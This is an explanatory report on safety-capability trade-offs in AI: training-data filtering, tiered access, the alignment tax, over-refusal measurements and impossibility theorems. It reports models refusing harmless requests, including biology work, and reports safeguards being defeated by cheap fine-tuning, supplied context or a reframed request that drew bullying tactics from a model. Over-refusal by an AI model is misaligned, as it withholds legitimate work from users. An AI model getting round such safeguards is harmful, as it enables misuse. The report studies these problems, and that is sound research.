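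The protection was uneven, because most of the performance loss was on a single family of viruses. On the family that includes influenza, the largest filtered model predicted the effects of mutations almost as well as the unfiltered one. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins removed the protection, restoring the lost performance in every model for at most about $80 of computing time.

Maiwald and colleagues estimate that the protection in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than 100 dollars to reverse. They read the 17 hours on two processors that O'Brien and colleagues report as the total for all four fine-tuning runs. If each run took 17 hours, reversing the protection would cost 170 dollars at the same rate of 5 dollars per processor-hour, an amount almost anyone could still afford.

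O'Brien and colleagues concede that the need for computing power will not stop an attacker, but they expect good fine-tuning data to be much harder to get. The people who made their biology documents and the related tests reported spending more than $200,000, and those documents are fairly harmless. Truly dangerous material would take more expertise to collect, and an attacker with that expertise may not need the model. This is a good argument about scattered or secret knowledge, but not about viral proteins, whose sequences are in public databases. It also fails once somebody publishes a suitable dataset or a fine-tuned model.

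### Facts supplied in the input

Filtering did little to stop models from using facts supplied in context. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and gave each one to the models with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Models with circuit breaking often failed to answer even then, because the method disrupts how a model processes any text on the subject. Models with both safeguards resisted more kinds of attack than models with either alone, but no model withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned it and supplied the abstract.

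The result is less alarming than it may sound, because the researchers chose questions that a layperson could easily answer with the abstract at hand. A good score therefore shows only that the model can understand text it is given. The risk is greater with an AI agent that can search the internet, because it might find and combine hundreds of papers that its user would never have read.

### What the tests do not guarantee

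All of these findings are test results. A blocklist does support one exact claim about the training data, that no remaining document contains two or more of the listed terms, but nobody can yet derive from it what the model is unable to do. O'Brien and colleagues note that a stronger attack than theirs might succeed. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that safety guarantees built on an incomplete understanding of a model may fail unexpectedly.

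Filtering also seems to work for knowledge but not for behaviour. When other researchers removed toxic and harmful text from training data, some of the resulting models were easier to provoke into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this difference arises because precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, so a model that is never trained on those documents lacks the facts. Rudeness or a willingness to help with a crime requires no precise knowledge, and a model can pick it up almost anywhere. If they are right, filtering can make a model less able to cause some kinds of harm but does little to make it less willing.

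### Where harmful and valuable knowledge overlap

Excluding knowledge can make a model less useful in two ways. The filter may remove harmless material by mistake, though better classifiers can reduce these errors. It may also remove knowledge that is both harmful and valuable, and even a perfect classifier would not prevent that loss.

Suppose that giving a model some piece of knowledge leads to harm h and benefit v. Leaving it out then improves matters by h − v. If h is 10, the improvement is 9 when v is 1 but only 1 when v is 9, although leaving the knowledge out prevents the same harm in both cases.

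Knowledge of how to build a biological weapon is closer to the first case. Few people legitimately need the most dangerous details, and a model without them can still write software, draft contracts and teach chemistry. But people who develop vaccines or prepare for epidemics need some of the same knowledge, because they have to understand what makes a virus dangerous. How useful the model remains to them depends on how precisely the developer can filter its training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that filtering seems to limit harmful capabilities better when it covers a broad field of knowledge than when it targets a narrow behaviour. Developers may therefore have to remove more biology than they would like.

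Computer security is closer to the second case. Defenders and attackers both have to find a flaw in a program before they can repair or exploit it. Defenders also often write code that exploits a flaw to check whether it is serious, and attackers can learn from a published repair where the flaw was. Much of the same knowledge is part of ordinary programming, so a model that had never read about how programs mishandle input would probably write less secure programs. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* mentions offensive hacking and defensive security as an example where it is still unclear whether filtering can work.

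At least one developer has tried to reduce a model's cyber capabilities during training. Anthropic's 2026 announcement, *Claude Opus 4.7*, reports that the company "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" these capabilities in that model, but it does not describe the method or give a figure for how much ability the model lost. Opus 4.7 is weaker at cyber tasks than Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but Mythos Preview is also more capable in general, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training. Anthropic also reports that Opus 4.7 is notably better at software engineering than its predecessor. If the reduction in cyber capabilities was large, that would be good evidence that one skill can improve without the other.

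### Excluding knowledge from the data, the weights or certain users

The h and v of a piece of knowledge depend on who can use it. If a model would find security flaws only for defenders, society would keep most of the benefit and avoid most of the harm. In computer security, developers of general models have mostly tried to restrict who can use the knowledge. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 with safeguards that detect and block high-risk cyber requests. It also invited security professionals to join a verification programme if they need the model for work such as penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission). It kept Mythos Preview available only to a limited group.

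Later in 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, with different safeguards. OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-6 Astra. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported in September that OpenAI would limit the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. These safeguards leave the dangerous knowledge in the weights, so they protect only as long as they hold and nobody steals the weights.

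Some developers of biological models exclude the knowledge from the training data instead. Maiwald and colleagues mention two open-weight examples. Evo 2, a DNA model, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes, and ESM3-open, a protein model, was trained without many viral proteins. These developers could not have relied on restricting certain users, because anyone can download the models and remove any safeguards.

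Data filtering is the hardest choice to revise. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes experiments on training data as expensive, prone to error and slow to give feedback. A developer who learns after months of training that the filter removed too little may have to start again. Removing too much is easier to fix. Rathi and Radford found that filtering has most of its effect early in training, so a developer could train on the full data at the end and give the resulting model only to trusted users. They expect this extra training to be reasonably efficient for a developer but still quite expensive for an attacker, although the 80-dollar cost that Maiwald and colleagues report suggests that it is not expensive for an attacker when the model is small.

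Removing knowledge from the weights makes it easier to offer two versions of a model. With gradient masking, a single training run gives the developer the full model before the part reserved for dangerous knowledge is deleted, and the restricted model afterwards. A hospital could use the full version while the public uses the restricted one. Unlearning also produces two versions, but the knowledge it removes is much easier to restore.

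O'Brien and colleagues also suggest that, because a filtered model can use what it reads, a developer could keep the dangerous knowledge in a separate database and let the model consult it only when working for a trusted user. Someone who stole only the weights would then not get that knowledge. This works better for facts that can be looked up than for skills such as finding flaws in software, which a model acquires through a lot of practice.

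The methods also give developers power over what people can learn from a model. *Position* (2026) argues that safety researchers are unintentionally building tools for censors. A keyword filter that removes documents about a virus could just as easily remove documents about a massacre, and a filter that uses a language model could remove a political viewpoint. When a model refuses a request, users know that the developer is withholding something, but they would find it hard to notice that a model had never learned about an event.

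The choice also depends on whether the danger comes from users or from the model itself. Restricting users doesn't stop a model from misusing its own knowledge, so a developer that keeps a full version for trusted customers still runs that risk on its own computers. The developer can avoid the risk only by never training the full version, but then it can't use a model with that knowledge for its own defensive work.

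## What safety training costs in usefulness

Most developers leave a model's knowledge in place and train the model not to use it harmfully. This avoids the losses that come with data filtering, but safety training may teach the model to refuse harmless requests and may make it worse at tasks that have nothing to do with danger.

### Why refusing everything can be optimal

Suppose a developer rewards a model only for avoiding harm. Let x be a request, y the model's response, and s(x, y) a safety score between 0 and 1. Training searches for the policy π, the model's way of choosing responses, with the highest average score:

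max_π E[s(x, y)].

The safety score is 0 for a harmful response and 1 for any other, including a refusal. A model that refuses everything is trivially safe and gets the maximum score. A model that refuses harmful requests and answers the rest could match it only by never making a mistake. If one in 1,000 of its responses were harmful, it would average 0.999, and training would favour the model that refuses everything.

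Developers can repair the objective by adding a helpfulness score, h(x, y), and giving safety a weight λ:

max_π E[h(x, y) + λ s(x, y)].

The result depends heavily on λ, the weight on harmlessness. Suppose an answer scores 1 for helpfulness, a refusal scores 0, and the answer is harmful with probability p. Answering is worth 1 + λ(1 − p) on average and refusing is worth λ, so the model should answer when p is below 1/λ. With a weight of 10, it answers when the chance of harm is below 10 percent. With a weight of 1,000, it refuses whenever the chance is above 0.1 percent, which may cover most questions about medicines or locks. As long as every answer carries some risk, a large enough weight makes refusing everything optimal again. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives Constitutional AI, a training method Anthropic published in 2022, as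 an example of mixing the helpfulness and harmlessness signals.

Another repair is to require a minimum level of usefulness. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, write the problem as

min_π L(π) subject to Perf(π) ≥ Perf(π_base) − ε,

where L measures how unsafe the model is, Perf is its score on general tasks, π_base is the model before safety training and ε is the loss the developer will accept. If the original model scores 80 and ε is 2, the safe one has to score at least 78, which rules out refusing everything. But the minimum protects only what the tests cover. A model could keep its score in mathematics and refuse every question about infections.

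### How often models refuse harmless requests

Over-refusal is when a model refuses harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. For example, a model might decline to explain how to kill a frozen computer program because of the word "kill". The first benchmark for this problem, XSTest, has 250 safe questions with wording that makes them look unsafe. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested six models in August 2026, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Depending on the model, they refused 0.4 to 2.8 percent of the XSTest questions, but 15.2 to 45.2 percent of the harmless prompts in FalseReject, a newer set.

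Developers have had years to train models against XSTest, so the low refusal rates may partly reflect training on that kind of question. Models refuse a smaller share of ordinary requests than the high rates suggest, because few ordinary requests resemble dangerous ones. If 1 percent of a novelist's requests do, a model that refuses 45 percent of that group would refuse fewer than 1 in 200 of the novelist's requests overall. If half of a toxicologist's requests do, the same model would refuse more than 1 in 5.

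Biologists are among the people most affected. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 47 sets of three protein-design requests. Each set describes the same kind of task for three targets at different levels of risk. In one set, the model has to design a protein that binds to an ordinary human protein, to one from the tuberculosis bacterium, or to a bacterial toxin on a US list of dangerous agents. In May 2026, 19 models refused between 0.1 and 94.6 percent of the requests across all three risk levels combined.

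A low refusal rate could mean good judgement or no caution at all. Three models did not refuse even requests from a separate set that any safe model should turn down. Weidener and colleagues therefore also use Youden's J, which here is roughly the refusal rate on risky requests minus the rate on benign ones. A model that refuses everything gets 1 − 1 = 0, and one that refuses nothing also gets 0. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, at 0.787, although it ranked seventh by overall refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 had a J 65 percent lower than earlier versions and was no better at detecting risky requests, which suggests that its extra refusals were mainly of harmless requests.

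A weakness of J is that it counts a model's refusal to design a protein that binds to a toxin as a success. Such a protein might be the start of a treatment, so the refusal is not obviously right.

Some of these refusals may not come from training. Of the refusals by Anthropic's models, 99.8 percent carried the same reason code, and Weidener and colleagues attribute this pattern to how users access the models rather than to the weights. If a separate filter is responsible, the company could reduce the loss of usefulness by adjusting the filter, without retraining the models.

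Refusals do more harm when a model runs a long task by itself, because the project may stop where a person could have rephrased the question. If a model has an independent 5 percent chance of refusing each step of a ten-step protein-design project, and any refusal ends the project, it will finish only about 60 percent of projects (0.95¹⁰).

### Rewarding safe answers instead of refusals

OpenAI changed its safety training in 2025 to reduce this problem. Its earlier models had learned to judge from the request whether to comply fully or refuse outright. Yuan and colleagues illustrate the weakness of this approach with two requests for the same technical details about igniting a material used in fireworks. OpenAI's o3 model gave full details when the request read like an engineering exercise and refused when the wording was blunter. A model trained this way could therefore refuse an honest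 technician who worded the question clumsily, yet give the information to a careful attacker.

The newer method, safe-completion training, judges the response instead of the request. The model first learns from examples to choose between answering directly, giving only general guidance, and declining with an explanation and safer alternatives. It then practises with the reward

r = h · s,

where h and s are scores from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and safety. A dangerous answer with h = 1 and s = 0 earns nothing, and neither does a bare refusal with h = 0 and s = 1. A safe, general answer with h = 0.6 and s = 1 earns 0.6. An equally weighted sum would give the dangerous answer and the bare refusal the same score as each other too, but that score would be 1 out of a possible 2, so both would still be worth a good deal.

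The product does not impose a strict safety limit. An answer with h = 0.9 and s = 0.7 earns 0.63, while the perfectly safe answer earns 0.6. How much risk the model learns to take therefore depends on how steeply the safety score falls for minor violations.

OpenAI trained two models that differed only in their safety training, one with refusals and the other with safe completions. Human reviewers, who did not see the company's policy, compared the models' responses to requests about illicit behaviour. They rated 90 percent of the safe-completion model's responses as safe, compared with 87 percent for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53 percent of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30 percent; the rest were ties. GPT-5 did better than o3 by similar margins, but the two also differ in many other ways.

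The errors also became less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, automated graders put 14.7 percent of GPT-5's unsafe responses in the two most harmful of four categories, compared with 42.7 percent of o3's. In the controlled comparison, the safe-completion model did worse in one area, giving slightly more unsafe answers to openly malicious requests for help with wrongdoing.

The automated helpfulness scores somewhat overstate how useful the new method is. On their scale from 1 to 4, a bare refusal gets 1 by definition, while a response that offers safety advice gets at least 2. The safe-completion model gained more than a full point on malicious requests, but much of that gain probably came from refusing more constructively. The gains on benign and ambiguous requests, where over-refusal is a problem, were small but statistically significant.

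*ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the existing boundary between requests a model answers and requests it refuses, but tries to make the refusals more informative. That would help someone whose request deserved a refusal, but a vaccine researcher whose request was wrongly refused would still not get an answer.

### Measured losses in other abilities

A model can also get worse at tasks unrelated to safety. Early studies looked at reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for responses that people prefer. According to *What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026), Ouyang and colleagues reported "minimal regressions" on standard language tasks in 2022. Lin and colleagues later found losses in translation, reading comprehension and question answering. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Lin and colleagues' best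 remedy was to merge models, in effect averaging the weights from before and after the training, and that a slight loss remained. People prefer helpful responses as well as harmless ones, so the losses from RLHF do not come from training for safety alone.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, isolated the effect of safety training more cleanly. They took s1.1-32B, a model that reasons at length before answering, and trained it for five passes over 1,000 harmful questions paired with suitable responses. In one version, DirectRefusal, each response was a short, fixed piece of reasoning followed by a refusal. In the other, SafeChain, the reasoning was long and specific to the question. Safety was measured by the share of 1,000 new harmful questions that the model answered harmfully, as judged by another model, and accuracy by the average score on three tests of mathematics and science.

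| Model | Reasoning accuracy (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, before reasoning training | 40.76 | 16.70 |
| After reasoning training | 63.40 | 60.40 |
| After DirectRefusal | 32.49 | 0.80 |
| After SafeChain | 56.31 | 30.80 |

Safety training with DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it cut the model's reasoning accuracy from 63.40 to 32.49 percent, a relative loss of 49 percent. This left the model worse at reasoning than it had been before reasoning training. SafeChain reduced accuracy by only 11 percent in relative terms, but the model still gave harmful answers nearly twice as often as it had before reasoning training.

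The results varied between models. On a test of graduate-level science, SafeChain lowered a DeepSeek model's score by only about 1 point. A larger DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain responses, and Huang and colleagues suspect that safety training does less damage when its examples resemble the model's own reasoning. On a third model, LIMO32B, SafeChain lowered accuracy by 8 points without improving safety, as the share of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5 to 30.5 percent.

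These figures are probably near the high end of what a careful developer would face. The safety training included no ordinary reasoning problems to help preserve the model's reasoning ability, and DirectRefusal trained it to reason very briefly. Brevity probably isn't the whole explanation, though, because *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a study in which safety examples with shorter reasoning gave a better trade-off between safety and usefulness. The paper also describes a method that freezes the weights most important for reasoning while safety training updates the rest.

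The measure of harm is debatable too. Huang and colleagues include a request for a Spanish swear word among their examples of harmful questions. After SafeChain training, the model still tried to answer but got the word wrong. A refusal would have improved its safety score, even though a language student would consider that a loss of usefulness.

Niu and colleagues try to avoid the tax by restricting how safety training can change the weights. Consider one layer of a network, which multiplies its input k by a table of weights W. Safety training changes W to W + Δ. If Δk = 0 for every input k that arises in general tasks, then

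(W + Δ)k = Wk + Δk = Wk,

and the layer works as before on those tasks. Suppose each input has three numbers and general tasks only ever use the first two. Safety training can then change how the layer responds to the third without affecting general tasks. To find such unused directions, the researchers ran 1,000 examples of common sense, mathematics and code through the model. Real models have few directions that are completely unused, so the method also treats nearly unused ones as free.

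Tests of the method on two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, measured safety by the attack success rate, the share of harmful or adversarial requests that get a harmful response. For the Llama model, the rate fell from 7.5 to 0.2 percent on one set of harmful requests and from 34 to 17 percent on another.

The loss of general ability was small. Niu and colleagues report declines of less than 1 percent on most tests and at most 2.67 percent on the exceptions, although the largest decline in their results is slightly bigger, from 96.15 to 93.23 on the Llama model's test of following instructions. Most mathematics and coding scores stayed within a point of their original values, and several rose. Other methods did far worse on the same model. Training on safety preferences alone reduced its school mathematics score from 75 to 63 percent, whereas the new method left it at 76. SafeRLHF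 lowered that score to 52 percent and also raised the attack success rate on the first set of harmful requests from 7.5 to 41 percent.

The amount of capability lost therefore depends greatly on the method, but the two studies should be compared with care because their starting models differed. Niu and colleagues started with models that already resisted most attacks, so they measured the capability lost in making those models safer still, while Huang and colleagues started with a model that gave harmful answers to 60 percent of harmful questions. None of the general tests in either study was designed to detect over-refusal, so a model could have started refusing more legitimate questions from toxicologists without its scores falling.

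The restriction also limits how safe the model becomes. When Niu and colleagues used more examples of general tasks to decide which directions to protect, the model kept more of its general ability but became less safe. More examples mean more protected directions, which leaves safety training less room to change the model.

### A geometric theory of the alignment tax

Young proposes a theory of how much room there is. At a given layer, a model's internal state is a list of d numbers, or a point in d-dimensional space. The theory assumes that safety increases as the point moves in one direction, and that a capability such as mathematics increases as it moves in another. It represents these directions as arrows of length 1, v for safety and c for the capability, with an angle α between them.

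Safety training moves the point by a vector δ. Developers usually penalise large changes during training, so the theory limits the length of δ to a budget B. The gain in safety, ΔS, is how far δ moves the point in the direction v, and the change in capability, ΔC, is how far it moves the point in the direction c.

The best possible trade-off follows in three steps:

1. Split the safety arrow into a part along c and a part at right angles to it, v = c cos α + n sin α, where n has length 1 and is perpendicular to c.
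2. The gain in safety is then ΔS = ΔC cos α + (movement along n) × sin α.
3. A change of ΔC in capability uses up some of the budget. By Pythagoras' theorem, at most √(B² − ΔC²) remains for movement along n.

The greatest safety gain for a given change in capability is therefore

ΔS = ΔC cos α + sin α √(B² − ΔC²).

For B = 1, the change that raises safety the most moves the point along v. It raises safety by 1 and changes capability by cos α. If the developer requires capability to stay the same, the greatest possible safety gain is sin α. Young's alignment tax rate is cos² α.

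| Angle | Capability change at the greatest safety gain | Greatest safety gain with capability unchanged | Tax rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| 60° | +0.5 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| 90° | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 120° | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| 180° | −1 | 0 | 1 |

Making the model as safe as possible also makes it more capable at 60° but less capable at 120°. The tax rate is 0.25 in both cases because squaring removes the sign, so the rate can't be used to tell whether safety and capability improve together or conflict.

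The problem is most obvious at 0°, where the formula reduces to ΔS = ΔC. Safety and capability rise together, so a developer can have the maximum of both. Yet Young calls the trade-off at 0° "linear and unavoidable" and says that a tax rate of 1 means any gain in safety requires a loss of capability. That description fits 180°, where ΔS = −ΔC.

The squared rate does determine the safety available to a developer who holds capability fixed. That safety is B√(1 − cos² α), which is the same at 60° and 120°. But holding capability fixed makes little sense at 60°, because the developer would give up half a unit of capability and 0.13 of safety for nothing. The paper covers this case in a separate result on negative taxes, but the sign does not appear in the tax rate itself.

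For a single capability, using cos α instead of cos² α would fix the problem. *SAVeR²* (2026) also keeps the sign, by subtracting a model's reasoning score before safety training from its score afterwards and counting only a fall as a tax. A developer can make that comparison only after training the model. Young's approach is attractive because someone could measure the angles before training to find out which abilities are at risk, but they would need to know whether the angle is 60° or 120°.

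The theory also predicts that the tax from accidental overlap shrinks as models grow, while the tax from abilities that depend on the same thing remains. Two unrelated directions in a space with d dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/d, so with 4,000 dimensions, 100 capabilities unrelated to safety add about 100/4,000, or 2.5 percent, to the combined tax rate. Doubling the dimensions halves this. Researchers could test the prediction by checking which taxes shrink in larger models. The prediction assumes that the number of capabilities grows more slowly than the number of dimensions, and it has the same problem with signs, because an overlap that persists could be a benefit.

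Young presents earlier findings as consistent with the theory rather than as evidence for it, and two of them fit poorly. The first is that safety training damages reasoning more than other abilities, but reasoning was the only capability that Huang and colleagues tested, so their results cannot support that comparison. The second is that the exceptions in Niu and colleagues' results were in mathematics and coding, but the largest loss in those results was in following instructions.

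A more basic problem is that the safety direction measures refusal of harmless requests as well as harmful ones. The theory relies on evidence that refusal corresponds to roughly a single direction in a model's internal state. If developers moved the model along that direction for every request, it would refuse more requests of both kinds. Safety, as the formula defines it, would increase as the model came closer to refusing everything. The loss of usefulness would be measured only if someone included willingness to answer harmless questions among the capabilities.

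### Whether safety can make a system more useful

Supporters of the idea of a negative alignment tax argue that some safety techniques also make a system more capable. They point to RLHF, which turned models that only continued text into assistants that follow instructions and are less likely to produce toxic output. Companies adopted it largely because customers preferred the result. If researchers found more such techniques, even developers with no interest in safety would use them. Supporters suggest looking for them in systems that take other people's interests into account, since a system that understands what others want is also easier to work with.

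Reasoning might be another example, because a model that reasons before it answers can check whether the answer would do harm. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compared 32 models and found that the three safest were all reasoning models. This is weak evidence that reasoning itself makes models safer, since the developers of those three may also have given them more or better safety training. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, teaching a model to reason raised its share of harmful answers from 17 to 60 percent. Reasoning probably helps a model apply safety rules, but the model still has to learn the rules and learn to follow them.

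Whether the alignment tax of RLHF is negative depends on which model is the baseline. Suppose a raw model can do 40 tasks out of 100, a version trained only to be helpful can do 80, and a version trained to be helpful and harmless can do 76. The harmless version does 36 more tasks than the raw model but 4 fewer than the helpful version's 80, a tax of 5 percent. A developer deciding whether to include the safety training needs the comparison with the helpful version. The results for safe completions have a similar limitation, because OpenAI compared the method with refusal training and not with a model that had no safety training.

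Developers can reward helpfulness and safety separately in preference training. Niu and colleagues tested a version of the Llama model trained on judgements of helpfulness alone. The success rate of attacks on it, measured on one set of harmful requests, rose from 7.5 to 57 percent, whereas training with the same algorithm on safety judgements lowered the rate to 5.7 percent. Helpfulness training hardly changed the Qwen model's rate. The experiment shows that a technique developed to align models can make some of them less safe when it rewards only helpfulness.

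Critics of the optimistic view argue that a safety technique can make AI more useful without making safe systems easier to build than unsafe ones. Suppose developers are 10 years from a powerful but dangerous AI and 15 years from an equally powerful safe one. A technique that brings both forward by 2 years has a negative tax in the everyday sense, because it improves every product that uses it. But the dangerous system still arrives 5 years before the safe one, and everyone has 2 fewer years to prepare. If the technique brings the dangerous system forward by 4 years and the safe one by only 2, the gap grows to 7 years.

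For example, RLHF can train a model to detect automated spam or to write spam that people believe. If writing convincing spam is easier than detecting it, a better training method may leave people with more spam, even though each model has become more useful to its owner.

Supporters can reply that companies will build more capable AI anyway, so it is better if the techniques they compete to adopt include some safety. This is a good reason to prefer a technique that improves both safety and capability to one that improves capability alone. It would fully answer the critics only if developers could not get the capability gain without the safety. That might be true of an AI whose skill at working with people depended on caring about them, but whether the skill does depend on caring is an open question, since a skilled fraudster also understands what people want.

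## Theorems that say safety and capability conflict

The capability losses measured after safety training depend on the method, so a better method might avoid them. Several recent papers claim to prove that some conflict between safety and capability will remain whatever developers do. Each proof relies on exact definitions, so its practical importance depends on how closely those definitions match what developers and users want.

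### Advice that attackers can also read

*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker et al., 2026) starts with a request for ways to make a coworker unhappy, which Claude Opus 5.5 refused. When the user claimed to expect such treatment from a coworker and asked what to watch for, the model listed tactics and gave examples of each. A bully could also send the second request. But there might be advice that only a victim can use, so the example does not yet prove that helping victims conflicts with withholding help from bullies.

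To settle the question, they study games in which whatever one player wins, the other loses. A defender plays against an attacker, and an AI gives advice that both can read. For example, a guard can watch one of two warehouses, and a burglar will rob one. The guard loses 3 if he robs warehouse A while she is at B, 1 if he robs B while she is at A, and nothing if she is watching the one he chooses. Her best strategy is to watch A with the probability p that makes her expected loss the same whichever warehouse he robs:

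3(1 − p) = p, so p = 3/4.

She then loses 3/4 on average, whatever he does. His best strategy is to rob A with the probability q that makes her expected loss the same whichever one she watches:

1 − q = 3q, so q = 1/4.

With thousands of options on each side, the hard part is finding out which options belong in the best strategies at all. Once the attacker knows the defender's best strategy, he can work out his own fairly easily:

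1. He notes which options her strategy uses.
2. He calculates how well each of his own options does against her strategy, and keeps the best ones, which will tie.
3. He solves a set of linear equations for the probabilities that make all the options from step 1 equally good for her.

The equations have exactly one solution because the theorem covers only generic games, which have no coincidental ties between payoffs. Almost all games are generic, since a tiny random change to the payoffs removes such ties.

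Mattsson and colleagues prove that three conditions cannot all hold:

- In every game, the AI tells the defender enough to compute her best strategy.
- In at least one game, the AI tells the attacker too little to compute his.
- Both players receive the same advice and everything they need to interpret it.

The proof assumes that the attacker can solve the linear equations and any problem the defender can solve. Advice that lets the defender compute her best strategy therefore lets the attacker compute it too, and then use it to compute his own. An AI that does nothing meets the last two conditions, as long as the attacker cannot solve every game without help, so the theorem puts no limit on safety for developers who are willing to give up helpfulness.

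The assumption that these games are hard to solve is less realistic than it sounds, because an ordinary computer can solve them in a reasonable time with a standard method called linear programming. An attacker who has a computer and a full table of payoffs may therefore not need the AI. The games are hard only in the sense that, as far as anyone knows, using many processors at once cannot speed up the calculation much.

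A second game avoids this weakness. The defender divides resources of different strengths between two targets, and the attacker strikes one target with a force equal to half the resources' total strength. The defender wins a tie on the right-hand target, while chance decides a tie on the left. The attacker should strike the left target two-thirds of the time if the defender can divide her strengths exactly in half, and half the time if she can't. Strengths of 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4 divide evenly, as 8 + 7 and 6 + 5 + 4, but nobody knows a fast method that can always tell whether a long list of large numbers does. If the AI advises the defender to send the 8 and the 7 to the left, the attacker can add them up, see that an even split exists, and work out how often to strike left.

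The theorem counts the attacker learning his best strategy as harm, but this need not hurt a defender who follows the advice. The guard who watches A three-quarters of the time loses 3/4 on average, even if the burglar has read everything she has read. The burglar gains at the expense of guards who never asked for advice. A guard who always watches A loses nothing to a burglar who always robs A, but she loses 3/4 on average to one who has learned to rob A only a quarter of the time.

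### Private, shared and partial information

Mattsson and colleagues can measure the loss more easily in a game about information. A treasure is equally likely to be in either of two places, and each player searches one. If only one player searches the right place, that player gets 1 and the other gets 0. Otherwise each gets 1/2.

With no information, each player expects 1/2. If the AI tells only the defender where the treasure is, she always finds it, and the attacker finds it half the time, so she expects

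1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1 = 3/4.

If the AI tells both players where the treasure is, they both find it and get 1/2 each. Shared advice therefore doesn't raise the defender's payoff, although private advice would have raised it by half.

Partial disclosure can help the defender without helping the attacker when some facts are of no use to him. Another of their games has four equally likely situations. In two, only the defender's choice matters, and she gets 1 if she chooses correctly and 0 if she doesn't. In the other two, only the attacker's choice matters, and she gets 0 if he chooses correctly and 1 if he doesn't. If an AI always reveals the situation, she gets 1 in the first pair and 0 in the second, which averages 1/2, the same as with no advice. If the AI reveals the situation only when her choice matters, she gets 1 in the first pair and an average of 1/2 in the second, or 3/4 overall.

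Some real advice is like this. Mattsson and colleagues asked Claude for an answer that would help the worried coworker only if that person was sincere. Claude's suggestions included keeping brief notes and talking to a trusted colleague, which are of little use to a bully. But a real victim might also have wanted the list of tactics, so the safer answer may still be less helpful. Choosing what to reveal can also be difficult. Even in a restricted class of security games, finding the public message that helps the defender most is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

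An AI that always does what is best for the defender can even make her worse off. In one game, which is not zero-sum, she is equally likely to be strong or weak, and only the AI knows which. Without the AI, the attacker makes a minor attack and she gets 2. With the AI, she gets 3 when she is strong, because the AI announces her strength and the attacker leaves her alone. When she is weak, the AI stays silent, but the attacker takes silence as a sign of weakness and makes a major attack, so she gets −10. Her average falls from 2 to (3 − 10)/2 = −3.5. The developer could avoid this loss by committing the AI in advance never to reveal her strength, so restricting what an AI discloses can make it more useful to the people it serves.

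### Knowing who is asking

The theorem no longer applies if the AI can tell the defender from the attacker and answer only her. In practice, any method of telling them apart will make mistakes. Let the AI in the treasure game reveal the location to anyone who passes a check, which defenders pass with probability d and attackers, independently, with probability a. The defender gains 1/4 when only she passes and loses 1/4 when only he does, so her expected payoff is

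1/2 + [d(1 − a) − a(1 − d)]/4 = 1/2 + (d − a)/4.

If 90 percent of defenders and 20 percent of attackers pass, she expects 0.675 and keeps 70 percent of the benefit of private advice. If attackers learn to pass as often as defenders, her expectation falls back to 1/2.

Developers already use such checks when they release their most capable models only to vetted users. Mattsson and colleagues also suggest encrypting the answer so that only the defender can read it, or asking questions that a real victim could answer more easily than a bully, such as what happened and how it felt. But a bully could make up the answers, and may well do so if the advice is useful enough. Better checks also tend to require more information about users, and they will exclude some honest people who cannot prove who they are.

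### A system that never gives a wrong answer

A different kind of theorem concerns a system's reliability. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove that no AI system can have all of these properties:

- **Accuracy:** it never gives a wrong answer, though it may abstain by answering "don't know".
- **Trust:** some group of people assume that it is accurate.
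- **Human-level reasoning:** it has some chance of solving every problem for which a person can give a provably correct solution.

In its simplest form, the proof concerns a system A that always gives some answer. Someone writes a program G that asks A whether G will eventually halt. If A answers "yes", G runs forever. If A answers anything else, G halts at once. The argument then runs as follows:

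1. If A answered "yes", G would run forever, and the answer would be wrong.
2. An accurate A therefore never answers "yes", so G halts.
3. Anyone who assumes that A is accurate has now proved that G halts.
4. A itself can never give that answer, so there is a problem that these people can solve and A cannot.

An accurate A cannot answer "no" either, since G would then halt, so it has to abstain.

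In this simple version, people who don't trust A could run G and watch it halt. Panigrahy and Sharan also construct a program for which people have to show halting on infinitely many inputs, which no number of test runs can establish. There the proof depends on assuming that A is accurate. It makes no difference whether people trust A because of a proof or because of a long record of correct answers.

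The result does not depend on special human insight. A person asked "Will you answer 'no' to this question?" cannot correctly answer yes or no, but a bystander may know what they will say. Likewise, another AI could solve the problem that A cannot. Developers could also train A to solve it, but that would produce a new system, and someone could write a new program that poses a similar problem for it.

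Similar constructions work for other questions, such as whether a program is harmless. A program can run A on itself and do something harmful only if A answers "yes". An accurate A abstains, so the program does no harm, but A cannot confirm this. Allowing some error does not entirely remove the problem. Panigrahy and Sharan also consider a system whose probability of answering "halts" only has to be within 0.25 of the true probability of halting. Such a system must still abstain on some program that provably halts with a probability of at least 99 percent.

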